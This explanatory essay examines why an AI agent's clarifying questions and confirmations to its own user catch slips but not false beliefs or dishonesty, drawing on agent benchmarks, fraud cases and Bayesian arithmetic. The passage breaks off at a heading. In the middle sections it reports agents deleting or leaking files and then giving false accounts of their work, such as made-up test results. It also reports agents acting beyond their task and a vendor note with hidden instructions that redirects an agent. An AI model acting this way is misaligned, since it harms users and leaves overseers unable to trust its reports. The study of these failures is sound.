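# Why an agent's questions to its own user fail as independent checks on intent

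## What does an agent learn when it asks its own user?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, editing files or making payments. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after producing an answer, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent as planning a step, taking it, looking at the result and adjusting, and repeating this until it finishes the task or needs a person.

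The user, sometimes called the invoker, is the person who gives the agent its task. The user's intent is what they want to bring about, which can differ from the literal meaning of the request. Users tend to write short requests, which leave things out. An agent that notices a gap can guess, search the files it can open for the missing fact, or ask the user. Agents commonly ask in two ways. A clarifying question is an open question about what the user wants ("Which of these two reports should I send?"). A confirmation is a yes-or-no question that asks the user to approve a proposed action ("Send the March report to the whole team?").

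An agent's questions normally go to the person who wrote the request. How useful the reply is depends on what the agent was unsure about. The user can settle some doubts in a single word but can add little on others beyond what the request already contained.

### One invoice, five doubts

Suppose an employee forwards an email to an agent and tells it to pay the attached invoice to the supplier's new bank account. The agent can read the company's mail and can make payments. It could reasonably be unsure about five separate things:

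- What does the employee want? The email thread may contain two invoices, and the employee may mean the full amount or the amount less a credit note.
- Are the employee's beliefs true? The employee thinks the supplier sent this invoice and has changed banks. The invoice may be a forgery.
- Does the employee have the authority to order this payment, at this size, to an account the company has never paid before?
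- Would the payment wrong somebody else, such as the real supplier, who would still be waiting for the money?
- Is the employee honest, or is the "new bank account" the employee's own?

Nobody knows what the employee wants better than the employee does. A colleague in accounts might guess from past payments that the employee means the March invoice, but if the employee then says "no, April", the guess was wrong. Users misremember and change their minds, and some only find out what they want once they see the options, but even then the correction has to come from them. Anthropic similarly separates the gaps an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent "that only the user can settle".

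The employee has less direct knowledge of where the invoice came from. They know that an email arrived with the supplier's name on it and a new account number inside, but it is the supplier who knows whether it has changed banks. If a fraudster wrote that email, the employee will still answer "yes, that's their new account" in good faith. The agent then learns only what the employee believes, which it could already have inferred from the request.

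An employee's authority comes from the employer, so an employee saying "I'm allowed to do this" doesn't make it true. The employee may well know the spending limit and may be able to point the agent to the rule, which helps, but people can be wrong about their own limits. The employee may also be unaware of other people's interests, for example if a colleague has put a supplier on hold over faulty goods, or may know about them and give them little weight.

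The user's answers are least useful for judging whether the user is honest. An employee will say that a payment is in order whether or not they are stealing the money. A detailed question may occasionally expose a careless liar, but a plain confirmation gives the agent almost no evidence either way.

A check on a request is independent if whatever made the request wrong would not also make the check pass. The same question to the same person can therefore be an independent check on one error but not on another. Suppose the agent misread the email and picked the wrong invoice. Asking "Do you mean the April one?" is an independent check on that mistake, because the misreading doesn't affect what the employee wants. If the employee mistyped the amount, reading it back will probably catch the error, provided the employee looks, since people don't usually make the same slip twice. But if the email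 is a forgery that led the employee to make the request, it will also lead them to answer "yes."

### How often agents ask, and about what

Figures from real use come mostly from programming, where agents first became popular. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. Newer users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

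The reasons for stopping are more relevant to the invoice. In 35% of stops, Claude Code was offering the user a choice between approaches, and in another 13% it was clarifying a vague or incomplete request, so roughly half of the stops concerned what the user wanted. In 21% it was seeking diagnostic information or test results, and in 12% missing credentials or access, all of which the user can fetch. In 11% it was seeking confirmation. None of the published reasons amounts to doubting whether the user's own information was correct, though the list covers only the common reasons and such doubts could be among the rest.

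Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but claims no more than that. The agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Plan Mode, a feature in which the agent lays out its whole plan for approval before starting, may also affect the figures, and Claude itself sorted the stops into categories. Programming is also a forgiving setting in which to study this, because a developer can run the code to see whether it works, while there is no such test for a payment to the wrong account.

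The mix has probably shifted since February. Companies have looked for ways to send fewer approval prompts, partly because users tune out repeated ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August and updated in October, an automated check now reviews each action by default on most of the company's plans, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. This check does much of what confirmations did, but it doesn't tell the agent which invoice the employee meant.

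*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an outside dataset, gives a less favorable picture. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to log their work with several programming agents, mainly Claude Code. The paper reports that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. This need not contradict Anthropic's finding, since an agent can ask more often than users interrupt and still ask rarely. A question would not have prevented every complaint, since some are about plain bugs. But much of the discussion about what the user wanted seems to happen after the work, when it could have happened before.

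Models differ widely in how often they ask questions when a task is deliberately left incomplete. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions on long office tasks with missing details, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Most first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the work. The spread was even wider in *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts on one set of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash never asked on a set of programming tasks. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when told that its user was present and waiting to help, but only 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. Asking also improved its results less under the second instruction.

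Models may not ask for clarification even when they can recognize that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous ("Who played Annie?", when there are three films). When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the question, no model responded with a clarifying question more than about 5% of the time. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models even less likely to ask.

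The gap overstates what the models knew. Several of them, when they had no passages to read, also called more than half of the perfectly clear questions ambiguous, so part of that 60 to 80% reflects a tendency to call any question ambiguous. The models were also fairly old, from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation, but newer ones still rarely ask. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine recent models on web tasks that simulated users had phrased in their own words. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked anything in more than 5% of cases.

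### What the answers are worth

To measure the value of asking, experimenters take a task that an agent can do and remove details from the instructions. They compare three conditions: full instructions, incomplete instructions with nobody to ask, and incomplete instructions with a user who will answer. The user is a second language model that has the missing details.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 500 reports of real software problems with some of the information withheld. All six solved more problems when they could ask questions, by as much as 74% compared with not asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information score, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. However, the prompt required the models to ask, because otherwise they mostly carried on without doing so. The result therefore shows how much answers can help an agent once it asks, but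 leaves open whether it would ask unprompted.

Later experiments left the decision to the agent. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as shopping, email and music. Some requests were ambiguous. Some were impossible as stated, so the agent had to report that and get a new goal. Others required confirmation before a consequential step, and 210 tasks combined two or three of these features. Pu and colleagues removed one or two pieces of information from long tasks that the agents they tested could handle when fully informed. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five planted gaps, which were either missing values or contradictions. An agent that missed even one gap failed the task.

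| Experiment and model | Full information | Nobody to ask | Free to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 78.1% | 12.8% | 41.8% |
| Pu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, tool-use tasks | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, database tasks | 90.7% | 5% or less | 39.3% |
| Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, programming tasks | 69.1% | 5% or less | 9.4% |

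The rows are not strictly comparable, since Pu and Trinh count a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeds, but they show the same pattern. Answers from the user help a great deal, tripling GPT-5.5's success rate in the first row, yet agents get only part of the information available. In the first two rows, asking closed about 44% and 58% of the gap between the success rate with no extra information and the rate with all of it.

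Part of the shortfall comes from questions that agents never ask. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in Trinh's database tasks and 35% in the programming tasks, while GPT-5.4 found 23% and 27%. Many of these gaps are not visible at the start. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database task but not use the database, it found only 11% of the gaps. Similarly, an agent handling the invoice would not know about the second invoice in the thread until it opened the thread.

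Poor questions account for more of the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that with prompting alone, models either asked on every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, attached a separate question-asking model to agents doing customer-service tasks. Before training, it asked 4.2 questions per task, and the success rate fell from 15.4% to 14.9%. They then trained it by rewarding questions whose answers raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task, and the success rate rose to 17.8%. The gain is small, but fewer, more informative questions worked better than many vague ones. Trinh and colleagues also trained a mid-sized model to ask better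 questions, and it completed more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

The October results from PersonaCUABench are the strongest reason for caution about expecting more questions to help. Task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 when simulated users phrased the request themselves. Only 24% of the 609 questions the agents asked were about a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the loss. In about 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent attempted something the user had mentioned but got it wrong, and a clarifying question would not obviously have fixed that.

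How much an agent's questions help also depends on what the instructions leave out. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 48 tasks with the goal, the context or the constraints either vague or missing, for 20,160 runs in all. The constraints are rules about which actions and data the agent may use and what needs approval, so they are close to the question of authority in the invoice case. When the goal was missing, agents got stuck and succeeded in only 12.5% of runs. The experimenters estimate that answers to the agents' questions would have raised this to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, about as often as with full instructions, but they broke an unstated rule nearly every time and no run succeeded. The estimated benefit of their questions was 3.2 percentage points.

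If anything, those estimates are generous, because nobody replied to the agents. Huang and colleagues substituted results from fully informed runs for the runs in which an agent had asked. The likely explanation for the difference is that a missing goal stops the work and so prompts a question, whereas an agent can keep working without knowing that a rule exists. If the employee's company requires a second signature for new bank accounts and the agent doesn't know about the requirement, the payment still goes through.

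Asking a user can still help when the user has a false belief. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule the payment for the end of the month on a credit card. The chatbot pays at once from the checking account and sets off overdraft fees. The customer was wrong about how the chatbot would act but knew what outcome to expect, and asking about the expected payment would have revealed it. In their tests on artificial planning problems, no model asked anything unprompted. When the prompt told the models to ask, they became much better at identifying the user's hidden goals in some of the problem types. A false belief about who sent an invoice is harder to correct by asking than one about the agent's own behaviour, because the customer does not know the missing fact.

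That difference also limits what can be concluded from the success rates in the table. The simulated users in these experiments have the right answer because the experimenters gave it to them. Chen and colleagues store it as a list of questions and answers, and their simulated user deflects anything that isn't on the list. The figures therefore measure how much a correct answer helps an agent that lacked it. That is a fair model of asking the employee which invoice to pay, but none of the experiments includes a user who has been fooled by a forged invoice.

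One task in AppWorld-UL comes close to the harder case. A user's brother has sent money and a shopping list, and the user passes the job to the agent, mentioning that the brother often forgets items. The money doesn't match the total price. When the agent points this out, the simulated user doesn't have the answer and asks the brother, who names an item he had left off the list. The user checked with him because the agent had found and reported a specific discrepancy. A bare "Shall I place the order?" would have given the user much less reason to check.

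## Why does the user's answer repeat the errors in the request?

A false belief, like the one behind the forged invoice, is only one reason an error can remain after the agent questions the user. A dishonest user has the same reason to mislead in the answer as in the request. The agent writes the question, so the user can end up approving the agent's own misreadings. People who see many prompts also stop reading them.

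### The same beliefs

Psychologists who study human error distinguish slips from mistakes. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), Donald Norman defined a slip as the error of doing something one did not intend. In *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), he applied the idea to computers, where the user's intention is right but the result doesn't match it. A mistake is an error in the plan itself. MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety* adds lapses, which are failures of memory, such as forgetting one's place in a procedure.

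The agent can usually catch a slip, such as an employee typing 81,000 instead of 18,000, by reading the figure back. It can catch a lapse, such as an employee forgetting that they paid the same invoice last week, by mentioning the earlier payment. But an employee who believes the forged email has made a mistake, and every detail the agent reads back will match what they have in mind.

Even a slip can get through a confirmation. Hußmann, in *Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, a set of lecture slides that draws on Norman's work, describes a user who tells a computer to remove a file called "most-important-work". The computer asks twice whether the user is sure, with the file's name on the screen throughout. The user says yes both times and notices the error only once the file is gone. Hußmann's explanation is that the prompt makes the user think only about the click in front of them, rather than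 reconsider the overall action.

So it matters which part of the request the question draws attention to. An employee who mistyped the amount has already decided to pay the supplier, and "Are you sure you want to pay?" draws attention to that decision, which was fine. "This is four and a half times their usual invoice. Is 81,000 right?" draws attention to the mistyped amount. Norman's advice relied less on questions. One of his 1983 design rules, as listed in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, is that people will make errors, so designers should make systems insensitive to them. Hußmann similarly recommends making the action reversible. That works well for a deleted file but less well for a bank transfer, because the recipient can move the money elsewhere within minutes.

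The false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018 shows how a confirmation step can fail to catch a mistake. An employee of the state's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning to phones across the islands. As UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) recounts, the Federal Communications Commission criticized the alert software for using the same confirmation steps and wording for drills and real alerts. It also criticized a design that let one employee both issue an alert and confirm it. Clearer wording would have helped someone who had picked the wrong menu item more than it would have helped this employee, who thought a missile was coming and wanted to send a real alert. The commission's investigators found that colleagues who heard the same recording had understood that it was an exercise, so asking one of them would probably have stopped the alert.

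Banks face the invoice problem in what British banks call authorised push payment fraud, where a criminal persuades a customer to send the money themselves. In March 2018 Fiona Philipp, a Barclays customer, sent £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. A criminal had convinced her and her husband that they were protecting their savings and helping investigators catch a fraud. Barclays telephoned her to check, and she sincerely confirmed that she wanted to go ahead because she already believed the criminal's story.

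Fraudsters also prepare victims for the bank's questions. They commonly warn that bank staff may be part of the fraud and supply a harmless reason for the payment, such as building work. The customer then has a false belief about the payment and a reason to distrust anyone who challenges it, so a warning can seem to confirm what the fraudster predicted. Neither the Philipp case nor a collection of similar cases can show how often this happens, because customers who stop after a warning leave no loss to investigate. Confirmations may well prevent some fraud, but they do so by making customers doubt the story, and a bare request for approval gives them little reason to doubt it.

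### The same interests

So far the employee has been honest. If the employee may not be, economists' model of cheap talk explains when an answer is worth hearing. A message is cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the receiver can't check it. Most replies to an agent's questions fit that description.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender who knows a fact sends a message to a receiver, who doesn't know the fact but has to choose an action. Both care about the result, but they would not choose quite the same action. In the best-known version, the fact is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants an action equal to *t*, and the sender wants one equal to *t* + *b*, where *b* measures how far their interests differ. Each party's loss is the square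 of the distance between the action chosen and the one they wanted.

Suppose *t* is how urgent a payment is. The company wants the agent to treat each payment according to its true urgency, but the employee wants their own invoices treated as slightly more urgent than they are, by *b* = 0.1. The agent asks the employee, "How urgent is this, from 0 to 1?"

If the agent took the answer at face value, an employee whose invoice had an urgency of 0.5 would say 0.6. The agent, knowing this, would subtract 0.1. The employee, knowing that, would add another 0.1, and so on. The agent therefore can't rely on precise answers, even though the two sides nearly agree.

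A coarser answer can be truthful. If the agent offers only "not urgent" and "urgent", and employees use the first for anything below 0.3, the agent treats "not urgent" as 0.15 and "urgent" as 0.65, the averages of the two groups. An employee whose invoice is exactly at 0.3 would like it treated as 0.4. That is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so neither answer is better for them. Employees below the boundary do better with "not urgent", and those above it do better with "urgent". Nobody gains by lying, so the agent learns roughly how urgent each invoice is.

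The boundary between the two answers lies at 1/2 − 2*b*. As the employee's bias grows, the boundary moves down, and fewer employees say "not urgent". At *b* = 0.25 it reaches zero, so everyone says "urgent" and the agent learns nothing. More generally, an answer with *N* distinct levels is possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows seven levels and a bias of 0.1 allows two. With no bias, the employee can tell the truth and the agent can believe it.

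The last case describes a question such as "Which invoice did you mean?", where an honest employee gains nothing by misleading the agent. At the other extreme, a thief wants the invoice paid whatever the facts about it, so the agent learns nothing from a "yes" to "Is this payment in order?" If one in a thousand such requests is a theft, about one in a thousand of those that get a "yes" is also a theft. The next section works out how informative an answer is when the user's and the agent's interests only partly overlap.

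An open question about purpose works slightly better than a yes-or-no one because the thief has to invent an answer. But if the agent asks "What is this payment for?", a thief who knows the business can easily reply "March maintenance, they've just changed banks", which is also what an honest employee would say. The question becomes useful when the answer includes something the agent can look up, such as an order number or a delivery date. The evidence then comes mostly from the company's records.

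One objection is that real people lie less than the model assumes. In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond pooled 90 experiments in which participants could earn more by misreporting something that nobody could check, such as a die roll. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. A direct question might therefore deter an employee who is tempted but undecided, though it is less likely to stop one who has already opened an account to receive the money. The experiments mostly involved ordinary volunteers and modest sums, whereas the people an agent most needs to detect have chosen to steal.

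### The agent's own wording

When an agent asks for confirmation, the user judges a description that the agent wrote. "Pay the March invoice from the supplier?" reads the same whether the agent has opened the right file or the wrong one. A user who meant the March invoice will say yes, and the agent may take that as approval of whichever file it has opened.

People can fail to notice a large difference between what they chose and what they are told they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested this in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, in some rounds, asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used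 a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. The figure was at most 26% when counting every kind of detection, including people who said afterwards that something had seemed odd. Participants detected more swaps when they had unlimited viewing time, but still no more than 27%, even when the faces looked less alike. Many explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the swapped face had, such as earrings. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

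The experiment is not direct evidence of how often an employee would approve the wrong invoice. A preference between two strangers' faces is slight, nothing depended on it, and few people expect an experimenter to perform a card trick. The employee may know the right amount and can compare it with a document. A later experiment, reported in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), is somewhat closer because it used written text and opinions that people might be expected to know well. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to complete a survey on moral questions and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements they had already rated. When participants read the statements aloud and discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversals. The experiment still involved deliberate deception and no money, so it shows at most that users may accept an agent's restatement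 of their request without comparing the two. Neither experiment's percentages are an estimate of how often users would do so.

Agents also describe their own actions badly. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files, or being open to such failures. Among the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately announced that no problems had occurred. The agents gave these accounts after the damage, whereas a confirmation question comes before the action, but both depend on the agent's understanding of what it is doing.

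Copying the exact command into the prompt removes the agent's paraphrase but doesn't necessarily make the action clearer. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step. A user who approves it authorizes whatever code the file contains.

### Habit

Frequent prompts wear people down, an effect known as approval fatigue, and drug alerts in hospital software cause similar trouble. Zhong and colleagues judged that user review had played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. Some reports involved both. In most of the 105, then, the user had turned off approval questions beforehand, so they had not misjudged one about the harmful action.

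Those numbers come from complaints, and nobody files a report when a prompt stops a deletion, so they can't show what share of approvals go wrong. An agent also produced most of the initial labels, which the researchers then reviewed. The collection leaves out reports in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, so it covers users who failed to catch an agent's error and provides little evidence about users who confirmed their own.

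For a user study in *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 users of AI agents through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Before the main experiment, only 3 of the 16 said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. The sample is too small to give a precise percentage, and people don't always describe their own habits accurately, though most would have little reason to exaggerate this one.

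When a user clicks "Always Allow", their answer also covers questions the agent hasn't asked yet. If the employee clicked it for a genuine payment on Monday, they have in effect already approved the forgery that arrives on Thursday. Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 agent actions. By their count, 291 actions went beyond what the user had originally approved, for example by deleting a folder in a different project. A standing permission for the whole tool would have allowed all 291.

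Repetition also makes past answers poor evidence of what the user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. Ten approvals for payments to new accounts don't necessarily show that the employee is happy with such payments.

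Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that cutting the number of prompts made the remaining answers worse. The study put 113 people who didn't work in the software industry in charge of an agent on a simulated day with 18 actions. Seven of them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest. A third group set its own rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

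People who saw all 18 prompts approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. Those with the model's help saw 10 prompts and approved 46.1%. Those who had written rules saw 10.9 on average and approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that reached them. That last figure excludes actions a "never" rule had already blocked, which could make the group look more permissive than it was. With the blocked actions included, 148 of the group's 245 out-of-task actions went ahead, or about 60%, which is still higher than in the other two groups.

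Yan treats the comparison of approval rates as exploratory, and some of the recruitment for the rule-writing group was not random. Some participants may also have wanted the lounge pass, which the study counted as overreach because the task didn't call for it. Even so, fatigue doesn't explain the pattern well, because the session took around eleven minutes and the people with the most prompts refused the most. Perhaps writing the rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk. They reported about as much control as the other groups, although more unrequested actions went through.

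Automation bias, people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves, could produce needless approvals even on the first prompt of the day. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. Both groups had the necessary information on the screen. In the same way, an employee may assume that an agent with access to the company's mail and payment history would have mentioned anything suspicious about the invoice, while the agent may be relying on the employee to know whether the supplier has changed banks.

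### Does giving a reason shift the responsibility?

An agent could ask the employee to state a reason for the payment even if it can't check the reason. An employee who writes "The supplier has moved banks, I've confirmed it" can be held to that claim, and if it is false, the company knows whom to ask. The written reason also makes lying a little riskier, because an auditor may later compare it with the facts.

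People can also make better decisions when they expect to have to justify them. In a follow-up experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer errors from relying on the aid. Similarly, an employee who has to write "I've confirmed it" may realize that they haven't and call to check. This gives a written confirmation an advantage over a button marked "Yes", though the advantage may disappear once employees learn to paste in the same sentence every time.

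But a person's responsibility for a payment does not show that the payment is safe. After the Philipps lost their money, Fiona Philipp sued Barclays. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no general duty to refuse or delay a payment that its customer had clearly authorized, though it let her pursue a narrower claim about efforts to recover the money. Her authorization counted heavily in deciding who bore the loss, but the bank could not learn from it who was receiving the money.

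Legislators and regulators can also shift responsibility from the customer to the payment firm. Since October 2024, British rules have required payment firms to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud on domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim, with exceptions for gross negligence. A customer who confirmed the payment can still be reimbursed. The rules leave the confirmation unchanged but move much of the loss to the firms, which gives them a stronger reason to find better checks.

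Asking for a reason is therefore worthwhile when the user would bear the loss and is entitled to take the risk. The user's reason is a weaker justification for going ahead when someone else would pay. The real supplier never agreed to let the employee's explanation settle the matter, and having the employee's name on file doesn't recover the money. It is also somewhat unfair to collect a signature from someone a fraudster has deceived if the agent had grounds for doubt and used the signature to dismiss them.

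### Asking about consequences

Showing the user what the action would do is more promising. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this on office tasks in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one task, which resembles the invoice case, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

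The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. The first, a conventional prompt, briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. It stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor, but it didn't label the action a violation. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe actions.

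| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Restriction and stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The share of unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the first row and the last. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and stating the consequence accounted for the final 8 points. That last difference is uncertain. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Stating the consequence made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary.

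Better prompts also had drawbacks. Volunteers took about twice as long to decide as they did with the short description, found the decisions more demanding, and refused more legitimate actions, which in daily use would mean more false alarms. They also had an advantage over real users, because half of the requests they saw were bad. Somebody who sees one bad request in several hundred would probably look less closely, however good the prompt.

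Yan's results suggest that plain wording isn't enough. Those prompts described each action in everyday language, with the data, recipient or amount, and people still approved at least 40% of the actions outside the task. Unlike Yan's prompts, the two more informative prompts in the Hossain study put the user's original restriction next to the action. People may more easily notice that an action breaks a rule when the rule is on the same screen. But the experiment added the restriction and the log together, so it can't separate their effects.

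Consequence-based prompts work only if someone or something knows the consequence. Hossain and colleagues used a separate monitor, rather than the agent's account, to record the agent's actions and track which files came from which sources. In a test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues' system holds an agent's file changes in a temporary area and shows the user which files would change before anything becomes permanent. It also shows the agent the effects of each command. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3.

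The forged invoice is harder because the agent can see which account the money will go to, but no record it can read shows that the account belongs to a thief. It can still tell the employee, "This account number first appeared in an email this morning. The last fourteen payments to this supplier went to a different account." That is much better than asking "Are you sure?", because the payment history doesn't depend on what the employee believes. An employee who had overlooked the change may now stop and phone the supplier. But a competent forger will have explained the new account in the email, so the employee may simply reply, "Yes, they've moved banks."

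## How much evidence does a correlated second answer add?

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. He is mocking the idea that a person can check one memory against another they cannot test.

Extra copies of the same newspaper add a little evidence. If a smudge on the first copy turned a 3 into an 8, the second will show the right figure. But if the reporter got the story wrong, every copy contains the same mistake. Similarly, a user's confirmation can catch a slip but usually repeats a false belief. Many second answers fall somewhere between another copy of the same paper and a rival paper with its own reporter, and simple arithmetic shows how much evidence they add.

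### A thousand requests

In an example with invented numbers, an agent receives 1,000 payment requests, of which 50 are wrong, and asks each user to confirm before it pays. Users confirm 98% of the right requests and 90% of the wrong ones. They confirm so many wrong ones because whatever produced the wrong request, such as a forged email, still affects the user when the agent asks.

The agent asks a thousand questions and hears "yes" 976 times, 931 times for a right payment request and 45 times for a wrong one. Asking therefore lowers the share of wrong requests only slightly, from 5% of all requests to 4.6% of the ones the user confirms.

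Now suppose the agent asks someone who hasn't seen the email and checks the payment against other records. This checker approves 90% of the right requests and 20% of the wrong ones, which leaves 855 right and 10 wrong. Only 1.2% of the approved requests are wrong.

| | User | More independent checker |
|---|---|---|
| Right requests passed | 931 | 855 |
| Wrong requests passed | 45 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 5 | 40 |
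| False alarms | 19 | 95 |
| Share of passed requests that are wrong | 4.6% | 1.2% |

The checker objects to 95 right requests in order to catch 40 wrong ones, and each false alarm costs somebody time.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains the difference. The odds that a request is right start at 950 to 50, or 19 to 1. An approval multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of approval if the request is right divided by the chance of approval if it is wrong. For the user, this ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, so the odds rise to about 21 to 1. For the checker, it is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, so the odds rise to about 86 to 1. If users confirmed wrong requests as often as right ones, the ratio would be 1 and even a sincere "yes" would add no evidence.

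A "no" from the user is much more informative than a "yes". Users refuse 24 requests, and 5 of those refusals (21%) are wrong. The agent should still stop in all 24 cases, because the user has withdrawn the instruction.

Combining the two checks helps only a little. If the user's errors and the checker's are otherwise unrelated, about 1.1% of the requests that both approve are wrong, compared with 1.2% for the checker alone.

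The user can also be the better check. Suppose that 40 of the 50 wrong requests contain typing errors, and that users notice all of those when the agent reads the details back but confirm the other 10. Then 1.1% of the confirmed requests are wrong and there are still only 19 false alarms, so asking the user works better than asking the checker on both measures. An agent, or the company running it, therefore needs to know which kinds of error are common before deciding that users are a poor check.

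The wording of the agent's question also matters. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues described in the previous section, the approval rates give a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 for the short description and about 3.5 for the prompt that stated the restriction and the consequence. If 5% of requests were wrong, approval would lower the chance of error to 3.1% with the first prompt and 1.5% with the second. Real users would probably do worse, because they see bad requests far less often than the volunteers did. The volunteers were also judging an agent's overreach, not requests they had made themselves.

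### The effective number of sources

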